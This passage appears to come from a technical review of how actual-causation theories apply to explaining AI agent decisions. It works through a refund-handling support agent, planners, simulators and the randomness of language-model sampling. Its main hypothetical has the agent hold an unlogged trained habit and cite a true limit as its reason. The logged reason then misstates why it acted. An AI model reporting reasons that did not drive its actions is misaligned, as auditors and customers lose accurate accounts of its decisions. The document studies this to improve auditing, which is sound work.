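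Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes judgements about actual causes, which they see as a way of assigning responsibility after the event, depend on opinions and values. They hold that the equations remain objective, because the ranking never changes what would have happened under an intervention. This division seems sensible for auditors. They can use the code to check whether a score of 0.95 for store credit would have changed the choice, and people can then argue about whether that fact deserves a mention. A company explaining its own agent could pick whichever norm makes the agent look best. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people have to defend the norms they use, as when a lawyer argues that a defendant caused some harm.

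### Asking why the agent did this rather than that

A customer who asks why she got cash often has an alternative in mind, as in "Why a refund rather than store credit?" This is a contrastive question, which compares something that happened (the fact) with something that didn't (the foil). Specifying the foil shortens the list of causes without any appeal to norms. Under rule 1, the program picked the refund over store credit because 0.9 is more than 0.6, and escalation and the bicycle are irrelevant to that comparison.

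Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how a belief-desire-intention agent can answer such questions. The method represents the agent's program as a tree in which goals branch into ways of achieving them, ending in actions. In the main example, an agent that wants coffee can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. An explanation combines the goals that an action served, the conditions that held or failed, and the agent's preferences among the available options.

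Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched the card has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's has two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use it. The second answer is shorter because the method drops everything that the fact and the foil have in common.

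The tree also records how the agent chooses at each branch, which the refund log does not. At one type of branch, the agent goes through the options in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds. The explanation then includes the failed conditions of earlier options and leaves out later options, which agrees with the verdicts for rules 2 and 3. At another type, the options have no fixed order, and the explanation includes the agent's preference for its choice over every other open option. This resembles rule 1, but the basic method infers the preference from the choice. For example, if the agent went to the kitchen when it could have bought shop coffee, the method infers that it valued kitchen coffee more. Someone who already knows the choice learns little from this, although Winikoff notes that programmers can add the values behind a preference to the tree.

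Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten parts. The results with people were less clear. The 104 participants who remained after Winikoff removed careless and inconsistent responses had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios, full ones in two others, and neither in the remaining two. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones (a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot). But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two scenarios people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people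 who read none.

In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation used tossing the pan as the foil. The method left out that the pancake has to be ready, because that is true either way. Participants who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all would have found the answer useless. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

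Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer the same type of question by pointing to an event in the agent's log. Their example is a household robot that orders beer online instead of getting one from the fridge. The method has four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the actual action, which is the plan for ordering beer when the fridge is empty.
2. It searches the plan library for plans that would have produced the foil, and picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.
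3. It lists the conditions that only the foil's plan requires. Here there is just one, that beer is available in the fridge.
4. It searches backwards through the log for the last event that made this condition false, and finds the moment when the robot dropped its belief that there was beer in the fridge.

Davies and Esfandiari tried this on three small programs, one each for the beer robot, a cleaning robot that skips a crowded room, and a car that avoids traffic. The method found a sensible event each time, but they did not test the explanations on people.

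Their method relies on something having blocked the foil. They write that if several plans were possible at the moment of choice, the log must also record why the agent selected one, such as the order of the plans or a priority. The refund is such a case under rule 2. Store credit's 0.6 was good enough, nothing blocked it, and the customer got cash only because the scaffold checks refunds first. Someone looking in the log for a failed condition to explain the choice would find none.

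### Planners and simulators

The refund log gives its scores as bare numbers. In a planner, each score has equations of its own, so an investigator can trace the causes further back. Many planners use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability T that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward R for each such step. The value of a state s is the best total reward that the agent can expect from there:

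V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is an action, s′ is a state it might lead to, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The planner takes the action with the highest expected value, so it follows rule 1.

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) turn this calculation into a structural causal model. They then look for actual causes of an action among the rewards, the probabilities, the values of later states or the features of the current state. They use the older Halpern-Pearl definitions of actual cause, not the 2015 one.

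In one example from Nashed and colleagues, a robot on a grid goes left, towards two goals with rewards of 80 and −50. If it had gone right, it would almost certainly have reached a third goal, with a reward of −40, and had a small chance of reaching a fourth, worth 100. Nashed and colleagues identify two of the four rewards as causes of the choice, the 80 on the left and the −40 on the right. The −40 gets the higher score for responsibility, which rises when fewer other things must change to reveal a cause's effect. So by this measure, the main cause of going left is a feature of the option the robot rejected. The reward of 100 isn't a cause because the model doesn't allow rewards above 100, so that goal couldn't have been more attractive.

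Nashed and colleagues also consider a version in which the robot earns a small reward for each repair. Then only the −40 is a cause, because the robot plans to get repaired repeatedly and never visit the goal worth 80. They point out that this exposes a badly specified objective. A log that listed only "left, chosen" and "right, rejected" would be the same in both versions.

About 200 people watched clips of simulated motorway driving and ranked seven explanations of what the car did, four from this method and three from earlier rules of thumb. When both approaches used the same type of information, people always preferred the causal version. For one move to the right, the rule-of-thumb explanation was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. In a second study of about the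 same size, participants imagined being either passengers or drivers who could take over. The two groups rated one of the four types of explanation differently, which fits Harding and colleagues' view that a good explanation depends on what the listener has to decide. These studies measured which explanations people liked, not whether the stated causes were correct. The reason to believe the causes are correct is that they come from the planner's own equations.

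If the equations are too complicated to analyse, a simulator can run the interventions instead. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model explains the behaviour of simulated cars. The model can make the simulator remove a car, add one or change how one acts, and it then receives the result. In one scenario, a car changes lanes to the left just as another car merges in front of it. When the simulator removed the other car, the first no longer had to avoid it. This is a but-for test, and its answer comes from rerunning the cars' driving software rather than from a language model's judgement.

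Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. All five models' explanations were rated more correct with the simulator than without it, by 8% to 18%. But the ratings came from another language model, not people, and covered only the best-rated explanation from each run. The rating model also had to predict the car's next action after reading each explanation. It did better with AXIS for two of the five models and worse for three, though the three declines were within or close to the margin of error. Even when the simulator's answers are sound, a language model may summarize them incorrectly.

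### When later steps respond to earlier ones

The refund was a single choice, and nothing reacted to it. But agents often make a series of choices while other people or programs respond. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the standard definitions of actual causality give some wrong answers in such cases.

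The but-for test goes wrong when an agent would have tried again. An assassin poisons a man's water at the first opportunity, and would have poisoned it at the second if it had still been clean. To save the man, we have to change what the assassin does both times. The test therefore gives a strange joint cause: the assassin poisoned the water the first time and did not poison it the second. Halpern's 2015 definition handles this better by holding the second action fixed, so that only the poisoning counts as a cause.

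The definition has trouble with another story, in which a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and puts it in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues think this is wrong, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected and the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Excluding abnormal situations doesn't solve the problem. The victim survives only if the poison and the antidote are in the same drink, which is abnormal given what the assassin wants and can see. If we exclude that situation, the death has no causes at all, not even the poisoning.

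A log of rejected options can lead readers to make this mistake. Suppose the support agent can check a customer's identity by email or by text message, and a thief sees which one it picks and breaks into that account. The agent picks email, and the thief breaks into the email account. Picking text message wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the thief would have broken into that account instead. But a reader who sees "email, chosen; text message, rejected" in the log will naturally think it would have, which is true only if the thief had still broken into the email account.

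Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of cause that takes into account what each decision-maker knew. It starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in the set counts as a cause only if whoever took it would have had the same information in the changed scenario. Otherwise, it is a background condition. In the bodyguard's case, changing the poisoning alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not in the set.

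The effect also appeared in simulations of a 12-move card game. In most games, at least two of the moves that Halpern's definition named as parts of causes failed this information condition. Correcting for the problems changed the players' shares of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on how the researchers calculated the shares.

The bodyguard's choice does explain why the poison was in the wine, so an investigator may still want to know about it. She can run both tests and report that a different choice would have saved the victim if the later steps had stayed the same, but not if they were free to change in response.

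### Keeping a record of abandoned options

Belief-desire-intention agents and planners have their alternatives written into their programs, but language models don't. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) argue in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* that this prevents language models from reporting on their own decisions. In their view, explaining a choice requires knowing what was rejected, because otherwise the report describes only an outcome, which could have come about without deliberation. Introspection therefore requires "a record of tried and abandoned branches". A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, works from a context that contains only the text that was kept, not the other words it might have produced at each step. Making the context longer doesn't add those words.

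Their own design stores a decision as one long string of bits that combines the goal, the method, the evidence and the rejected alternative. Because the combining operation is exactly reversible, the system can later recover each part, including the alternative. They demonstrated the underlying memory on a large graph of academic mentors but report no experiment on introspection, so for now this is an argument for an architecture they are developing.

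The argument does explain why a log of alternatives seems more informative than a log of actions. But a scaffold that writes rejected options and their scores to an ordinary database already keeps such a record, whatever the model's context contains. Davies and Esfandiari's method doesn't need one, since it reconstructs the foil from the plan library. And under rule 2, a perfect record of the abandoned options would contain two scores that caused nothing. Chuma and colleagues seem to recognise that recovering the alternatives isn't enough to find out which choice mattered. For that, they propose replacing an earlier choice with a different one, running the process again and comparing the results. (A model can also write its alternatives into its context before it acts, but whether that text affects the action is a separate question.)

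### Where the scores came from

We can trace a planner's score back to the rewards and probabilities that produced it. In the refund case, the scaffold's code shows how it used the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but not how the language model produced them.

Suppose the customer threatened to post a bad review, and that without the threat the model would have given the refund only 0.55 and the other options the same scores. Under rule 1, the threat caused the refund, because store credit would have won with 0.6. Under rules 2 and 3, it didn't, because 0.55 is still enough to pass. So whether the threat caused the refund depends on the selection rule and on how far the threat moved the score. An auditor can find the rule in the code, but can't learn from the code or the log whether the score without the threat would have been 0.55 or still 0.9.

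## What if several reasons would each have led to the same action?

The threat made a difference only if nothing else would have kept the refund's score high enough. But an agent can have several reasons for an action, and its log may record only one. Suppose training left the support agent's model with a habit, written down nowhere and absent from the log, of granting refunds to anyone who complains. The customer complained and asked for $80, so either the limit or the habit alone would have been enough for a refund.

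Let L be 1 if the amount is under the $100 limit, the reason given in the log. Let H be 1 if the agent has the habit, and let A be 1 if it pays. Whether L caused A depends on how these reasons lead the agent to pay.

### Which reason produced the refund?

Two more variables describe the steps in between. R is 1 if the agent approves the refund by applying the rule about the limit, and G is 1 if it approves out of habit. Here are three possible agents:

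```
Rule first:     R = L
                G = H and not R
                A = R or G

Habit first:    G = H
                R = L and not G
                A = G or R

Both at once:   A = L or H
```

The rule-first agent checks the limit, finds that $80 is under it and approves the refund without relying on habit. If the amount had been over the limit, the agent would have paid anyway, out of habit. This is preemption, and the equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy. L fails the but-for test, but if we set L to 0 and hold G at its actual value of 0, the agent does not pay the refund. L is therefore an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. H is not, because the agent still approves by the rule when we remove the habit.

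The habit-first agent approves before it gets to the rule, so H is a cause and L is not, the reverse of the rule-first case. The model may still write "the amount is under the $100 limit", since that is true and the scaffold requires a reason. Its log entry would then be identical to the rule-first agent's.

In the third agent, both reasons, L and H, operate together, so the action is overdetermined. As in the forest fire with lightning and a match, only the pair is a cause under the 2015 definition, while L and H are each a full cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition.

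So the same entry is correct for the first agent, wrong for the second and incomplete for the third. Running more tests on L and H wouldn't reveal which agent wrote it. If we substitute the first agent's intermediate steps into its last equation, we get

A = L or (H and not L)

This equals 1 when L is 1 and equals H when L is 0. The same is true of "L or H" and of the last equation of the habit-first agent, so all three agents pay unless L and H are both 0. An investigator who sent each agent a request for $130, trained the habit away, or did both would get the same result from all three. To tell the agents apart, she has to observe or change R and G, which the log omits.

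If the scaffold's code carries out the two steps, a record of which branch ran would supply R and G. If both steps happen inside the language model, there may be no such record, and the steps may not even be separate there.

For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. If a manager only lowers the limit to $50, all three agents will still give $80 refunds, because she also has to remove the habit. The difference does matter to a customer who wants the real reason for a decision, or to an engineer checking whether the logged reasons are true.

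*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes a similar effect in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace a system's failure to faults in its parts. In one example, adding a variable for the combination of two existing events produced a logically equivalent model, but one of the two events no longer counted as an actual cause under the original definition.

### Who has to show that a reason was preempted?

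Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes that "preemption requires proof" when the intermediate steps are missing. An event counts as a cause if it would have made the difference once we removed some of the known causes, unless something shows that it was blocked. The proof is that Billy's rock didn't hit in the bottle example, and that G was 0 in the rule-first agent. Under this default, an investigator without a record of R or G would have to count both the limit and the habit as causes.

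This default seems reasonable when she knows about both reasons, but she can't apply it to a habit she has never heard of. It also favours the company, which only has to show that refunds would depend on the limit if the habit were absent. The logged reason then counts as a cause until someone proves otherwise, even if the agent was the habit-first one.

Dyrkolbotn objects that Halpern's 2015 definition excludes some causes without such proof. In his example, one dose of poison is enough to kill Bob. Jane gives him half a dose and Julie gives him a whole one. By the 2015 definition, Jane's poison is not part of a cause of his death, because he would have lived if Julie had given him nothing. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give him half a dose, changing her action alone would not have saved him. Jane's poison would then be part of a cause, although both women did the same things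 as before. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's contribution should depend on options that Julie didn't take.

An agent that adds up considerations could have the same structure. Suppose it pays the refund when the total weight in favour is at least 1, and that the limit adds 0.5 and the habit adds 1. Under the 2015 definition, the limit is not part of a cause of the refund if the habit could have been absent. If training could only have weakened the habit to 0.5, the limit is part of a cause. An investigator who names the causes therefore has to say which alternatives she allowed for each reason, as well as which reasons were present.

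### When many votes agree

Some scaffolds sample several answers to the same question from the model and take the majority answer. If a scaffold samples 11 answers and all of them favour a refund, changing any one would not change the result. This is another case of overdetermination, because a majority needed only six.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much an event mattered to an outcome. They define the event's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. An event that isn't a cause gets 0. If the vote is 11 to 0 for the refund, five votes have to change to make it 6 to 5, when each remaining vote for the refund is decisive, so each of the 11 votes has a responsibility of 1/6.

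| Votes for and against the refund | Changes needed (N) | Responsibility of each vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001 to 0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The 2015 definition gives the same figures. At 11 to 0, changing any six votes would defeat the refund and changing fewer would not, so each of the 462 possible sets of six votes is a cause. Woydt and colleagues use a version of the measure that divides 1 by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. Here the cause contains six votes and no variables are held fixed, so each vote again gets 1/6.

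These numbers can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the credit. For example, eleven votes with 1/6 each add up to 11/6. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a system for tracing bad outcomes in groups of AI agents, uses the same measure and includes a warning that its values need not sum to 1.

The measure also gives the limit the same score, 1/2, in two of our three agents. In the rule-first agent, L gets 1/2 because it is one event and we held one variable, G, fixed. In the agent where both reasons operate at once, L gets 1/2 because it is one of two events in the cause. Only the habit's score differs between these agents, at 0 in the rule-first agent and 1/2 in the other. In the habit-first agent, L gets 0. Chockler and Halpern allow probabilities to be attached to different models, so an auditor who considered the three agents equally likely could give the limit an expected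 responsibility of 1/3. But she would have no basis in the log for considering them equally likely.

Counting votes can also hide a cause that several votes share. Suppose that six of the 11 answers favoured a refund only because of the limit, and the other five only because of the habit. A request for $130 would have changed six votes and defeated the refund by 6 to 5. The limit is then a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1, even though each vote has a responsibility of only 1/6. If only five answers had depended on the limit, the refund would still have won by 6 to 5, and the limit would not be a but-for cause. The recorded vote is 11 to 0 in both cases, so the auditor needs to know what each answer depended on.

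### Choices that only change the route

Now suppose the agent has decided to pay and lists two ways to do it. It can call the payment company's API, an interface for programs, or fill in the web form that human staff use. The log shows that the agent chose the API, which it scored 0.9, and rejected the web form, which it scored 0.6. Either would have paid the customer $80.

Philosophers call such a choice a switch. In Ned Hall's standard example, a railway engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives exactly when and how it would have otherwise. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) reports that, on the majority view, flipping the switch doesn't cause the arrival.

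Let S be 1 if the agent picks the API and 0 if it picks the web form:

```
API  = S
FORM = not S
A    = API or FORM
```

If we change S, the customer still gets the refund, so S fails the but-for test. But Halpern's 2015 definition lets us hold FORM at its actual value of 0. If we do that and set S to 0, the agent uses neither route and the customer gets no refund. The definition therefore counts picking the API as a cause of the refund.

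This is the wrong answer for a customer who asks why she got her money back. The logged choice does explain why the payment went through the API, which could matter to an engineer if, for example, the web form has an extra fraud check. Agents make many choices like this, such as which tool to use or which file to open first. A log can record the scores and reasons for every one of them without explaining why the agent set out to do the task.

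Whether a case counts as overdetermination can also depend on how we describe the outcome. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a server that receives files from two users, Alice and then Bob. It might keep the first file, keep the last, or merge them. If we ask why the server holds the particular content it does, the cause is Alice's request under the first policy, Bob's under the second, and both under the third. But if we ask only why it holds any content at all, the outcome is overdetermined under all three policies, and both requests are causes. Two agents that write to the same customer record could raise the same problem, and a log entry that reads only "record updated" would not show which of them determined its content.

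Lee and Bareinboim argue that how finely to describe an outcome depends on the question being asked. "Why did the bottle shatter?" contrasts shattering with not shattering, so the description can leave out whose rock broke it.

### Rival definitions

Definitions of actual causation differ on these cases partly because they rely on two different ideas, dependence and production. An outcome depends on a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, and a cause produces an outcome by bringing it about through a chain of intermediate steps. In the rule-first agent, the limit produced the refund, but the refund didn't depend on it.

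The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test of causation that focuses on what produced the outcome. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Some set of conditions that were actually present was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the cause. It doesn't matter whether another set would also have been enough. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) translates this test into structural equations and allows chains, in which one NESS cause leads to the next.

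In the rule-first agent, L is a NESS cause of the refund because L was enough for R, and R was enough for A. No such chain leads from H, because G was 0. When both reasons operate at once, each is a NESS cause because each is a sufficient set by itself.

However, the NESS test counts too many things as causes. Suppose the customer asked the rule-first agent for $130. The amount is over the limit, so the rule doesn't approve it, and the habit then takes effect and the agent pays. Each step passes the NESS test, so "the amount was over the limit" counts as a cause of the refund. Beckers calls the equivalent result for Suzy and Billy unacceptable.

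An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoids this by requiring that some alternative to the cause would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. This handles the switch correctly, because picking the web form would also have led to the refund. But it gets preemption wrong. L = 0 would also have led to the refund, through the habit, so the definition doesn't count L as a cause, even though the agent actually approved by the rule.

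Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, therefore compares the routes. The limit led to the refund only through R, while an amount over the limit would have led to it only through G, which wasn't on the original route. The limit counts as a cause because it affected how the refund came about. Lee and Bareinboim point out that the same reasoning makes the switch a cause again, since the API and the web form are also different routes.

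Their own definition, productive actual causation, has three conditions:

- **Dependence.** Changing the event, if necessary together with some other variables, would prevent the outcome, and no smaller set of those changes could. The other variables must be ones that the change to the event leaves as they were. Unlike in Halpern's 2015 definition, we can set them to values that they never had.
- **Production.** A chain of variables leads from the event to the outcome. Every intermediate variable changes when we make the changes above, and each is itself a cause of the outcome.
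- **Asymmetry.** If the alternative to the event had happened instead, it would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

For the rule-first agent, changing L also changes R and G, so only H can serve as the other variable. Setting both L and H to 0 stops the refund, but setting just one of them to 0 doesn't. L meets the second condition because R, which changes with L, is a cause of the refund. L also meets the third, because if the amount had been over the limit, the refund would not have depended on that. This avoids the strange scenario that Halpern's test needs, in which the habit is present but has no effect. H fails the production condition because G is 0 whether or not the agent has the habit. In the switch, changing S changes both API and FORM, so we can't hold either fixed. Changing S alone leaves the refund in place, so S isn't a cause.

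| Question | Halpern (2015) | Beckers and Vennekens | CNESS | Lee and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first: did the limit cause the refund? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Habit first: did the limit cause the refund? | No | No | No | No |
| Both at once: did the limit cause the refund? | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch: did picking the API cause the refund? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

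Lee and Bareinboim publish a similar comparison, in which only their own definition gives the expected answer for preemption, overdetermination and the switch. The comparison also includes a 2025 definition by Beckers for models that involve chance, which gives the same wrong answer as CNESS for the switch.

Their success still depends on how someone writes the model. If we leave out R and G and treat the habit as a permanent part of the background, the rule-first agent's equation becomes "A = L or not L", which is a switch, so the limit is no longer a cause. If we leave out R and G but keep H as a variable, the equation becomes "A = L or H", and the limit is a cause again. Lee and Bareinboim accept this. They hold that telling preemption from a switch is a question about the model, and that no definition can settle it without the intermediate steps.

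A similar problem arises when a backup withdraws early. Suppose Billy sees Suzy throw and decides not to. If the equations treat his decision as an automatic result of her throw, the definition classifies the case as a switch and doesn't count her throw as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim offer two remedies. We can describe the outcome more specifically, as "shattered by Suzy", or we can treat Billy's decision as a voluntary act that we may hold fixed, as the law does when a person's free choice intervenes. The second remedy would be awkward for an AI agent, because the modeller would have to declare which of its steps were voluntary.

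### Do we need a single definition?

The comparison assumes that each case has a correct answer, which everyone can recognise by intuition. Beckers challenges this way of judging definitions in his criticism of the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have proposed seven definitions in seven papers. They divide them into three competing types:

- Counterfactual accounts ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause.
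- Factual accounts start by leaving open whether the cause and the outcome occurred, then suppose that the cause did, and ask whether the outcome follows.
- Regularity accounts ask whether the cause belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome under the laws.

Andreas and Günther consider the second and third types more plausible than the first. But Beckers proves that their newest definition, a factual one, is equivalent to one of their regularity definitions. He then rewrites it as a counterfactual definition and proves that this version is also equivalent. The three definitions give the same result in every case in Andreas and Günther's framework, so no example could be a reason to prefer one type over another.

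His second criticism concerns the examples. In their earlier papers, Andreas and Günther held that the structure of the equations distinguishes preemption from a switch. Some of their later definitions also depend on whether the backup was "deviant", for instance by violating a moral norm. Beckers gives two stories to show what follows. In the first, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the second, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The equations are the same, and it seems natural to say that each trainee caused the outcome. But the supervising surgeon's readiness is not deviant, so these definitions imply that the trainee surgeon didn't cause the patient's survival.

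For the rule-first agent, the latest definition would make the limit a cause of the refund if the hidden habit violated the shop's policy, but not if the policy encouraged generosity. The shop's policy seems a poor basis for deciding whether the logged reason was the real one. Beckers concludes that intuitions can't serve as fixed, shared data when their own proponents have revised them. This also weakens the case for Lee and Bareinboim's definition, insofar as it rests on getting the standard examples right. Beckers's own CNESS definition relies on a similar appeal to intuitions about examples, since he introduced it to correct the verdict on preemption.

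*Counterfactual Spaces* argues that none of the definitions of actual causation it reviews should be treated as the definitive one. It cites Fischer, who argues for several concepts of actual causation instead of one. The algorithms in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) take the test for dependence as an input, so users who prefer a different definition can supply a different test.

*AUDITA* combines the two ideas behind the rival definitions. It first discards any message between agents whose effect never reached the outcome, which removes preempted backups. It then applies Halpern's 2015 definition to the rest and calculates degrees of responsibility. If the rule and the habit were separate programs that sent messages, the first step would correctly remove the habit in the rule-first case. It probably wouldn't remove the choice of the API, because that choice led to the payment, so the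 choice would then be a cause under Halpern's definition.

Having the equations matters more than which definition is chosen. Woydt and colleagues' procedure for listing every actual cause doesn't cover models with unknown parts, and it ran out of memory at 16 variables on a 32 GB machine. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm typically took less than a second on random models with 20 variables when each variable depended on at most three others. Either method could easily handle the refund if someone supplied the model.

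An auditor who had the model could also avoid the word "cause". She could report that the agent approved the refund by applying the limit, and that it would have approved the refund out of habit if the amount had been over the limit. Supporters of all four definitions could accept that report, even though they disagree about whether the limit was a cause. To write it, she would need to know about H, R and G, and the log entry contains none of them.

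## What would the agent have done otherwise, if its output is partly random?

The agents we compared for the limit and the habit were deterministic, so each had only one response to a request for $130. Real agents are rarely deterministic. If a shop sends the same request to a language model twice, the model may grant a refund the first time and offer store credit the second. The claim that the agent would not have paid without the limit then has no clear meaning, because the agent might not have paid with the limit either.

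The randomness comes from how a model writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a program called the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that ends the output. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0 the sampler should always take the most likely token, but *Causal Agent Replay* notes that the output of hosted models varies even then, because of rounding and the way providers batch requests, and that some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

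*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue, we can't attribute the new continuation to the swap, because random sampling could have changed it completely even with "blue" left in place. Likewise, if we delete the $100 limit from the support agent's prompt, run it again and get store credit, we can't tell whether the deletion or the random sampling made the difference.

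### Reusing the noise

Chatzi and colleagues make the changed text the only difference between the two runs by keeping the random draws the same. They use a sampling procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token t, the sampler draws a random number u(t) from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability p(t), and picks the token with the highest total:

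next token = argmaxₜ [log p(t) + u(t)]

This selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires. But all the randomness is now in the numbers u, which act as exogenous variables in Halpern and Pearl's sense. Once we know them, the output follows from the input by a deterministic equation, and we can ask what would have happened otherwise in three steps:

1. Recover the noise of the actual run.
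2. Change the input.
3. Generate the text again with the same noise.

For the first step, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token so they can regenerate the same random numbers later. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, work without such a record. They infer from the text which random numbers could have produced it, and sample from those.

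The method has a property called counterfactual stability. The output can switch to a different token only if the change of input raised that token's probability by a larger factor than it raised the original token's. In Chatzi and colleagues' example, a model has two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and it picks A. If a change of input moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the model would still have picked A. This matches how people usually reason, since a change that favours what happened shouldn't have prevented it. (The guarantee can fail if the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as many do.)

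However, using the Gumbel distribution is a choice. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two sampling mechanisms can produce the same results under every intervention but imply different answers about what would have happened on a particular occasion. They justify using the Gumbel distribution mainly by its long use in research on how people make decisions.

### Running the model again

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for a much simpler approach. Running the model on a different prompt shows what it might have written in response to it. Repeating this gives the probability of each answer.

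Beckers treats each token as truly random, given the text before it, because a sampler is meant to make random choices. In practice, a deterministic program produces a computer's random numbers from a starting value such as the time of day. If we took that into account, the answer to "What would the agent have done without the limit?" could change when we added "if it had also been Wednesday", but nobody who asks the question cares about the day. If each token is truly random, the actual run shows only how the model responded to the actual text. Every later token depends on the whole prompt, so once we change the prompt, nothing we observed carries over, and the probabilities are those of a new run.

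This works with any model that accepts prompts. The shared-noise method needs access to the sampler, which most commercial providers don't give.

### One refund, two answers

Suppose the agent makes its choice by generating one token, "refund" or "credit". It chooses "refund" with probability 0.6 if the prompt contains the clause about the $100 limit, and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't. In this case, the prompt contained the clause and the agent chose "refund". What is the probability that it would have chosen "credit" without the clause?

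With two options, the Gumbel method is equivalent to drawing a number v uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and refunding if v is below the probability of a refund. The agent refunded, so v was below 0.6. Without the clause, it would not have refunded if v was between 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance of that is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. If we had stored v, we would know whether the agent would have refunded without the clause.

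With a fresh run, the earlier refund tells us nothing, so the chance is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

It helps to imagine 100 requests like this one, of which 60 led to refunds:

| If the clause had been absent | Shared noise | Fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 60 refunds, how many would not have happened | 20 | 36 |
| Of the 40 refusals, how many would have been refunds | 0 | 16 |
| Total refunds | 40 | 40 |

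Both methods predict 40 refunds, so an experiment that only counts refunds can't distinguish between them. They differ in how much they allow individual cases to switch from refund to no refund while others switch the other way.

If a manager wants to know what will happen to future requests when she deletes the clause, she needs the fresh-run figures. Without the clause, 60% of such requests will fail to get a refund, and she can check this by running the agent. An auditor who wants to know how many of last month's refunds happened only because of the clause is asking about what Judea Pearl called the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, given that both occurred. The 1/3 is one value for this probability, but it depends on the Gumbel assumption. Beckers shows that deterministic models which fit the same probabilities can give completely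 different counterfactuals. Here, such models can give any value from 1/3 to 1, so shared Gumbel noise gives the lowest possible one. If a deterministic process with hidden noise made the choices, the auditor can safely say that the clause was needed for at least 20 of the 60 refunds.

To explain an action using fresh runs, we have to compare two sets of runs, one with the change and one without. The fresh-run figure of 0.6 does not by itself measure how much the clause mattered. Suppose we change the customer's name instead, and the probability of a refund stays at 0.6. A fresh run still has a 40% chance of producing no refund, compared with zero under shared noise, even though the name makes no difference.

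Beckers objects to using shared noise for explanations because it favours outputs close to the original, whereas a counterfactual explanation should identify small changes to the input that produce a different output. He accepts that stability is useful for other purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples, and shows how to impose it without shared noise, by removing the outputs that stability rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In our case, deleting the clause makes store credit more likely, so stability doesn't rule it out and the answer is still 0.6. The 1/3 therefore comes from reusing the noise, not from stability itself.

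### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

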